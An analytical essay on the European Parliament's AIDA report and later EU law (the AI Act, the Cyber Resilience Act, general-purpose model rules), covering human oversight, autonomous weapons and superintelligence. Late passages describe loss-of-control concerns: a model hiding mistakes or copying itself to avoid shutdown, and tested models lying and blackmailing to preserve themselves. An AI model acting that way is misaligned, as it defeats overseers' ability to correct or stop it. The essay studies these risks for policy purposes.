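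### Logs, stop buttons and a human in the loop

The AIDA report addresses failures in use mainly in paragraph 142, which recommends that developers of high-risk systems keep secure logs of what the system does so that investigators can trace faults. Where relevant, developers should also build in "stop buttons" and keep a human in the loop, which usually means that a person must approve a decision before it takes effect. People should always be able to understand the system's output and reasoning.

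Voss had asked only for the logs and for "kill switches" (draft paragraph 118). The committee's additions sound stricter but conflict with other parts of the report. In paragraph 139, members accepted that explainability may not always be achievable. They had given a reason in paragraph 14, where they described machine learning systems as more complex and opaque than older AI. In paragraph 57, they wrote that keeping a human in the loop is "not feasible in all cases".

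Human approval also does not solve automation bias, which members raised in the same paragraph. People who trust a system too much let it make decisions it was only supposed to advise on, and they lose the practice they need to correct it. Voss's draft added that experts cited such overreliance as a major factor in several aircraft crashes (draft paragraph 44). The committee deleted the reference to the crashes but added safe design, trained supervisors and "meaningful human oversight" as remedies.

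Members did not define meaningful oversight, although an expert had offered them a definition. Anja Dahlmann of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs named two minimum requirements: a human operator must understand the situation and have options to intervene. Her remarks are recorded in the European Parliament's *The External Policy Dimensions of AI* (2021), AIDA's working paper on a joint hearing held on 1 and 4 March 2021. She was speaking about weapons, but her test also works for civilian systems. A stop button lets an operator intervene but does not ensure that they understand the situation.

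### An operator and an automated power grid

In an automated regional power grid, for example, a controller adjusts batteries and generators every two seconds because supply has to match demand at every moment. A supervising operator who needs thirty seconds to check each adjustment can check only one in fifteen. Requiring approval for every adjustment would make the controller too slow to keep supply matched to demand.

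The operator can still approve slower and more serious decisions, such as cutting off a district to prevent a wider blackout. But if 999 out of 1,000 of the controller's recommendations are sound, an operator who checks them all will rarely find a mistake. When a sensor fails or an attacker sends the controller false readings, the operator may be out of practice and inclined to accept a bad recommendation.

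A stop button helps only if the operator notices the problem in time, and pressing it can be dangerous. If an AI system controlling a power grid switches off while demand is rising, it may cause the blackout that the operator wanted to prevent. The safe solution is to hand control to a simpler backup system. Axel Voss, the rapporteur, had wanted developers to let people halt a system "immediately". The committee instead wrote "safely and efficiently", which suits a power grid better.

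The three paragraphs are most consistent if "human in the loop" means different things for different decisions. On this reading, people set limits in advance for fast adjustments, approve slow and serious ones, and can switch to a backup at any time. Pieter Elands of the Dutch research organisation TNO had described a similar principle at the hearing, under which a system acts within boundaries set by people.

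"Comprehensible" would then mean that the operator understands enough to act. The controller might show that it recommends cutting off a district because two power lines are overloaded, and the operator could compare this with other instruments without having to trace every calculation. But a simple explanation may leave out the actual reasons for the recommendation, and the operator may not be able to tell.

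One passage does not fit this reading well. Members asked for a stop button only "where relevant", but they wrote that people should "always" be able to understand a system's reasoning. Taken literally, that would rule out many machine learning systems for high-risk uses. Members probably did not intend a ban, since they welcomed such systems in medicine and energy. Still, a regulator could not enforce paragraph 142 as written.

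### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

In the AI Act, lawmakers chose something close to the looser reading. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, using measures suited to its risks, autonomy and context. They must be able to interpret its output, override it and stop the system in a safe state. The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

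Article 14 also requires providers to enable supervisors to remain aware of automation bias. This duty is modest, because the grid operator may understand automation bias and still lack the time or independent information to check a recommendation.

Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a high-risk system's life cycle. AIDA's members had mixed errors and faults with attacks, but Article 15 has separate rules for attacks, including data poisoning and adversarial inputs. Both articles cover AI used as a safety component in electricity supply, but the Digital Omnibus has postponed them along with the other duties for high-risk systems.

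AIDA deserves limited credit for these articles. François Arbault, a Commission official, told the March 2021 hearing that the coming proposal could include record keeping, robustness and human oversight. The Commission's April 2021 proposal covered stop buttons, automation bias and data poisoning seven months before Voss presented his draft.

The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is closer to the general product rules that members wanted in paragraph 277. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must design products securely, deal with vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years, and use the CE marking to declare compliance. The Act requires them to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026 and to meet most other duties from 11 December 2027. High-risk AI systems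 that meet the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act.

### Automated escalation and autonomous weapons

A European Parliament research briefing (2025) notes that the AI Act does not apply to military uses, although some experts expect it to influence later debate on them. Arbault had told the hearing that the Commission had no legal basis for covering military uses. AIDA could therefore do no more than ask governments to act on some of the gravest dangers in its report.

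Members warned in paragraph 51 that AI in military command centres or missile launch facilities could escalate "an automated reciprocal conflict", particularly if the systems lack control procedures and are used improperly and without oversight. Voss's draft had described the danger more clearly, saying that a conflict could escalate before humans could detect what was happening, understand it and intervene (draft paragraph 38).

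Speed is dangerous even when both sides follow their procedures. One country's system may interpret the movement of missile launchers as preparation for an attack and recommend a higher state of alert. The rival's system then detects the change and recommends raising its own side's alert. As with the trading programs, the systems can together cause a disaster even if each follows its rules. If commanders have only minutes to decide, automation bias makes it harder for them to stop the escalation.

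On autonomous weapons, members argued in paragraph 52 that machines cannot make the judgements the law of war requires, such as distinguishing civilians from fighters and weighing civilian harm against military advantage. They added that AI could lower the threshold for using force by reducing the risk to a country's own soldiers. In paragraph 53, they wrote that armies were already using lethal autonomous weapons in conflicts.

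Members called for a binding treaty to prohibit fully autonomous weapons (paragraph 292). For all other lethal AI weapons, they wanted a person to remain in the loop and take responsibility for selecting the target and using lethal force. Among the experts at the hearing, Elizabeth Minor of the campaign group Article 36 had wanted a treaty, while Dahlmann had suggested that a mix of binding law and more flexible rules might work better. Elands had warned that states could not fully prohibit weapons that lack meaningful human control until they agreed on what that term meant.

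His objection is serious, and automation bias makes it stronger. A soldier who approves dozens of computer-generated targets an hour, with a few seconds for each, is formally in the loop but may do little more than press a button. A treaty based on paragraph 292 would need to specify how much time and information the soldier must have, but members set no such standard.

Governments had still not begun negotiating a binding treaty by late 2026. Seven countries, including the EU members Austria, Belgium and Ireland, proposed negotiations on a rulebook before a UN conference in Geneva that November, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Nearly 100 countries supported negotiating a legally binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

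On 21 November, the participating states agreed to work on an international instrument over the next two years but did not commit to making it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement, while campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The talks take place under a convention whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block the treaty AIDA asked for.

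## General AI and superintelligence, in the report and in later EU debates

The AIDA report discusses weapons and power grids at some length, but it covers AI that could match or surpass people mainly in two short paragraphs. Paragraph 15 describes the AI of the time as "narrow" or "weak", able to solve only clearly defined tasks in niches such as chess or image recognition, and "no more than a tool that provides recommendations and predictions". Paragraph 16 adds that many fears of AI rest on "hypothetical concepts such as general AI, artificial superintelligence and singularity".

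Members did not define general AI, superintelligence or the singularity there. General AI usually means AI with abilities as broad as a human's. A superintelligence would far surpass the best human minds. The singularity is a supposed point at which machines improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer predict what follows.

### How the machine takeover left the text

In the draft report, Voss had been more explicit about the danger and more confident in dismissing it. He wrote that such AI could in theory shift power from humans to machines that "could even break free from human control", though he saw "significant doubts" that anyone could build it (draft paragraph 13). He also denied that the EU needed to rewrite its laws completely "to prevent intelligent machines from taking over" (draft paragraph 8).

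The committee dropped both passages. In paragraph 16, it now warns only that machines might outperform human intelligence "in many areas", and does not explain why anyone would fear that.

Most of the new wording has a counterpart in the European Parliament's first volume of amendments. Members proposed these changes to draft paragraph 13:

| Proposed by | Change | In final paragraph 16? |
|---|---|---|
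| The Left | Delete the paragraph | No |
| Voss and EPP colleagues | Replace the loss of human control with machines that surpass human intelligence in every field | Yes, but "in many areas" |
| Voss and EPP colleagues | Call research, monitoring and precautionary measures prudent | No |
| Greens | Add that AI has already caused racial and sex discrimination | Yes |
| Benifei and eight other Socialists | Ask legislators to take the risks of AI-based decisions seriously | Yes, reworded |
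| Benifei and eight other Socialists | Add that, according to several experts, existing methods with more data and computing power might replace human intellect in many tasks | No |

In his amendment, Voss described the idea that intelligent machines could endanger humanity as improbable, but also called for some precaution against it. The committee accepted neither addition.

Members also disagreed about draft paragraph 8. Tudorache and his Estonian colleague Andrus Ansip wanted to keep the line about intelligent machines but drop the denial that other new threats might require new laws. Benifei's group removed the mention of machines and asked for the relevant laws to be updated. The Left reversed Voss's sentence to say that the EU would have to rewrite some laws to counter new threats or to stop machines from taking over. That was probably a quick edit rather than a considered forecast,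 since the same group wanted to delete the paragraph on superintelligence. With so many versions proposed, removing the sentence was an easy compromise.

No AIDA witness who raised long-term loss of control has come to light.

### The argument in paragraph 16

Members did not set out paragraph 16 as a formal argument, but it amounts to one:

1. Many fears of AI concern general AI and superintelligence, which are hypothetical.
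2. It is doubtful whether anyone can build them.
3. AI already causes demonstrable harm, such as discrimination.
4. Legislators therefore need to address the harm that AI causes now.

The conclusion is correct but limited. Members proposed no action on advanced AI in this paragraph, though they did not tell legislators to ignore it. The first two steps of the argument are a poor reason for proposing nothing.

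A hypothetical danger may be likely or unlikely. Engineers plan for a meltdown before they build a nuclear plant, while the danger is still hypothetical. Rejecting one of the three concepts also does not require rejecting the others. Someone can reject the singularity and still expect general AI, and a system far better than people at hacking could be dangerous even if it can do little else.

In the second step, members doubted that general AI was achievable "with our technologies and scientific laws". Technological limits and scientific laws are separate grounds for doubt. The limits of technology in 2022 are weak evidence of what technology will be able to do in 2032. A scientific law that ruled out general AI would settle the matter, but members named none, and the human brain shows that a physical system can have general intelligence. Computers may be unable to reproduce what brains do,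 but that is also a conjecture.

Doubt is also compatible with a serious risk. Suppose a member is 95 per cent sure that nobody will build a superintelligence in the next twenty years, and thinks that people would lose control of one in ten such systems. The chance of losing control is then:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 1 in 200

The committee's measure of risk combines likelihood and severity, so by that measure a 1 in 200 chance of a worldwide catastrophe would deserve attention. But the calculation depends on two inputs that nobody can measure, and anyone can produce an alarming result by assuming a large enough disaster.

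The third step is true, but it has no bearing on how dangerous later systems might be. A health ministry can treat seasonal flu and still prepare for a pandemic. To conclude that legislators should address only present harms, members would also have had to assume that legislators lacked the time or money to address both present and future ones. That may be true of a large new law, but it is hardly true of the research and monitoring in Voss's amendment.

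### Why precaution stopped short of general AI

In paragraph 85, members treated disagreement among expert forecasts as a reason for precaution. Experts disagreed at least as much about general AI, but in paragraph 16 members treated this mainly as a reason to set the subject aside.

EU case law offers the fairest reply. In 2002 an EU court rejected Pfizer's challenge to a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. The judges held that authorities may act before science has fully proved a risk, but not on a purely hypothetical risk based on conjecture. Paragraph 85 concerns applications that companies are developing and deploying, so a regulator can examine a product, name its provider and require tests. In early 2022, there was no superintelligence for a regulator to test. Strict rules for one might have burdened ordinary software companies without making anyone safer.

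This is a good reason not to have banned general AI in 2022, but a weaker one for doing nothing, because precaution can also mean funding research or watching for warning signs. Benifei's group had suggested watching whether existing methods kept improving with more data and computing power. Members themselves complained in paragraph 86 that slow legislation forces policymakers to "play catch up" and to favour rules for uses already on the market, yet paragraph 16 encourages the same habit.

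Parliament had been more open to the possibility in its February 2017 resolution on robotics, which AIDA listed among its sources. The resolution accepted that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. In April 2020, François-Xavier Bellamy, a French member of Voss's political group, tabled an amendment in the culture committee. Parltrack's *4 Amendments of François-Xavier BELLAMY related to 2020/2015(INI)* shows that it included almost the same statement and gave it as a reason for human control and checks on AI decisions. Bellamy may have kept that statement from the text he was amending. Two years after the amendment, AIDA's members responded to the same possibility with doubts.

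### Narrow AI after GPT-3

Paragraph 15 was out of date when members adopted it. OpenAI had introduced GPT-3, a large language model, in mid-2020, a few months before AIDA first met. OpenAI trained the model to predict the next fragment of a text. Without further training, it could translate, answer questions, do simple arithmetic and write short news stories when a user described the task or gave a few examples. Readers could barely distinguish the stories from human work.

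A good defence of paragraph 15 is that GPT-3 was unreliable. It made things up, lost track of long texts and failed at harder arithmetic, so it was certainly not general AI. But it was something between narrow and general AI, and members had no category for that. A weaker defence is that predicting text is itself one clearly defined task, because the word "narrow" no longer excludes much if every job that people can do in writing counts as a single task.

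The description of AI as a tool for "recommendations and predictions" also becomes inaccurate once someone connects a model to other software. If the model predicts the next command and a program executes it, the prediction becomes an action. The self-driving car, which Members use as an example in paragraph 15, already works in a similar way.

As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI models have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. The same models also write and translate text and analyse images.

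The nine Socialists around Benifei proposed adding a paragraph to the report's description of AI, stating that leading laboratories were now aiming for systems with many uses, which brought risks unlike those of specialised AI. They cited a Stanford report on foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many purposes. The committee left this out of the description, but it did use a phrase the nine members had proposed for the preceding paragraph, that AI could solve only "clearly defined" tasks. The final text therefore makes AI sound narrower than Voss's draft had.

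### A model without a fixed use

The omission mattered because members wanted to classify an AI system's risk by its "concrete use" and context (paragraph 134), and a general-purpose model has neither when its developer puts it on the market.

Suppose a large company sells access to a language model. One customer uses it to translate menus and another to rank job applicants. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, so the second customer has to show that its product is accurate and fair. But that customer may be a firm of ten people that has never seen the training data and cannot retrain the model. The large company could fix a flaw in the model itself, but it has no duties because the model has no specified use. If a thousand firms build products on the model, each has to look for the same flaw. If a criminal uses the model to write malware, there may be no product for a regulator to classify.

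Experts raised this problem at a parliamentary hearing on the AI Act on 21 March 2022, the day before AIDA voted on its report. The draft Act would then have exempted general-purpose systems. Jones (2022), in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*, summarises the hearing for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that works on large-scale risks from technology. The summary is a participant's account, because the group's president, Max Tegmark, spoke at the hearing.

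Tegmark asked Parliament to apply the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to general-purpose systems. He argued that the exemption would shift liability from the American or Chinese companies that own such systems to the European companies that use them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted vendors to test the systems at the source. Catelijne Muller of the Dutch organisation ALLAI compared the systems to chemicals, whose makers are responsible even if they do not know how a buyer will use the product. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies said the Act assumed "one AI system, one type of risk, one user".

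These arguments were mostly about who should be responsible for what, and accepting them did not require a belief in superintelligence. Tudorache seemed receptive and, according to Jones, said the Act should have "as few exclusions as possible". The next day he and Benifei voted for the AIDA report, with its account of narrow AI. Their joint draft of Parliament's position on the Act followed in April. It contained no amendments on general-purpose AI, according to Open Future's *IMCO LIBE draft report*.

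### From use to capability

ChatGPT changed the debate within months of its release in November 2022. In March 2023, Tegmark's institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In April, twelve members of Parliament working on the AI Act, including Benifei and Tudorache, replied with their own letter. They found parts of the institute's letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed much more political attention, and they asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to call a world summit.

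In June 2023, Parliament included duties for foundation models in its negotiating position on the AI Act. France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct written by the companies themselves, but lawmakers agreed on binding rules that December.

The AI Act now has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. The legal definition, which Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reproduces, covers a model that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". This closes most of the gap in paragraph 134, because the law covers a model based on what it can do, even before anyone has chosen a use for it. Providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of the training data.

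Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Engineers often estimate that number as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of text fragments in the training data. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion fragments, the result is:

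6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³

GPT-3 was therefore about thirty times too small for the stricter rules, although it would probably count as a general-purpose model today.

A computing threshold is easy to check but is a crude measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold. The Commission can designate such a model on other grounds, but someone has to notice it first. RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* points out that the EU and the United States started with different thresholds, and that neither had well-developed standards for identifying the risks.

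The AI Act clearly goes beyond paragraph 16 in one respect, because its definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm as well as actual harm. A provider therefore cannot wait until damage is demonstrable before acting.

### Loss of control becomes an official concern

In September 2023, Commission President von der Leyen told Parliament that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, repeating a statement that many AI researchers and company heads had signed that May. In May 2025, she said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected it in 2026. A politician's forecast is not strong evidence about technology, but she was now planning for something that AIDA's members had called speculative three years earlier.

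The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Providers of the most capable models commit to assessing four systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Loss of control here means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Voss's draft had included a similar phrase about machines breaking free, which the committee removed.

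The fear behind it is that a capable model could resist being switched off even if it had no hostility to people. Developers train a model by rewarding results, and it may learn a goal slightly different from the one they intended. It cannot achieve any goal once it is switched off, so a capable model might hide its mistakes or copy itself elsewhere. The stop button that members recommended in paragraph 142 works only if the system does not act to prevent its use.

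Some members of Parliament now speak openly about the risks of advanced AI. At a meeting there in February 2026, Benifei called loss of control a real threat and said "We need to deal with the risk", according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. PauseAI, which took part in the meeting, campaigns for a halt to superintelligence development. Ondřej Kolář of the Czech Republic warned that "something terrible might happen" unless the pace of development is regulated, and the Belgian Green Saskia Bricmont saw momentum towards a moratorium.

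PauseAI names four of Parliament's 720 members in its account, and people who accept such an invitation are likely to be sympathetic already. Benifei's statement is also a smaller change of view than it seems. In a 2021 amendment, his group wrote that general AI was not foreseeable in the near future, but also that existing methods could possibly replace human intellect in many tasks.

Russell told the meeting that most experts put the chance of human extinction at 10 to 50 per cent if companies succeed in building a superintelligence. That probably overstates how many experts hold this view. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Russell also mentioned AI systems that were willing to lie and blackmail to preserve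 themselves. The best-known examples come from simulations that researchers designed to provoke such behaviour, so they show that it can happen but not how often it would in ordinary use.

Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, said with some justification that lawmakers had not designed the AI Act for a race to superintelligence. The Act requires companies to manage risks, but it sets no limit on how capable a model may become. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a developer uses only for research before putting them on the market, which could matter if companies use unreleased models to build better ones.

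### The case for present harms

Other critics think that the EU has moved too far in this direction. The concern was already present in AIDA. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Damian Boeselager insists on need to fight against discrimination* reported that Boeselager, a Green member, stressed discrimination when the committee debated its amendments in January 2022. Timnit Gebru, who had testified at AIDA's hearing on bias, made the broader case with three co-authors in March 2023, in reply to the call for a pause. They argued that the call distracted from harm that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. They also argued that talk of all-powerful machines flatters the companies that build them and makes human decisions look like the work of technology.

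The objection is sound insofar as a legislature can debate only so much at once. But it does not show that the later dangers are unreal, and some safeguards help with both present and later harms. Outside testing can reveal whether a model discriminates and whether it helps people write malware, and incident reports are useful whatever the cause of the harm.

The EU's timetable nevertheless partly supports the critics. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, whereas the Digital Omnibus has delayed most duties for high-risk systems. The Commission said the delay was needed mainly because technical standards were unfinished, so concern about superintelligence was probably not the cause. But in late 2026, a company that trains one of the most capable models has to assess the model's systemic risks, while a company selling software that ranks job applicants does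 not yet have to meet the Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight.
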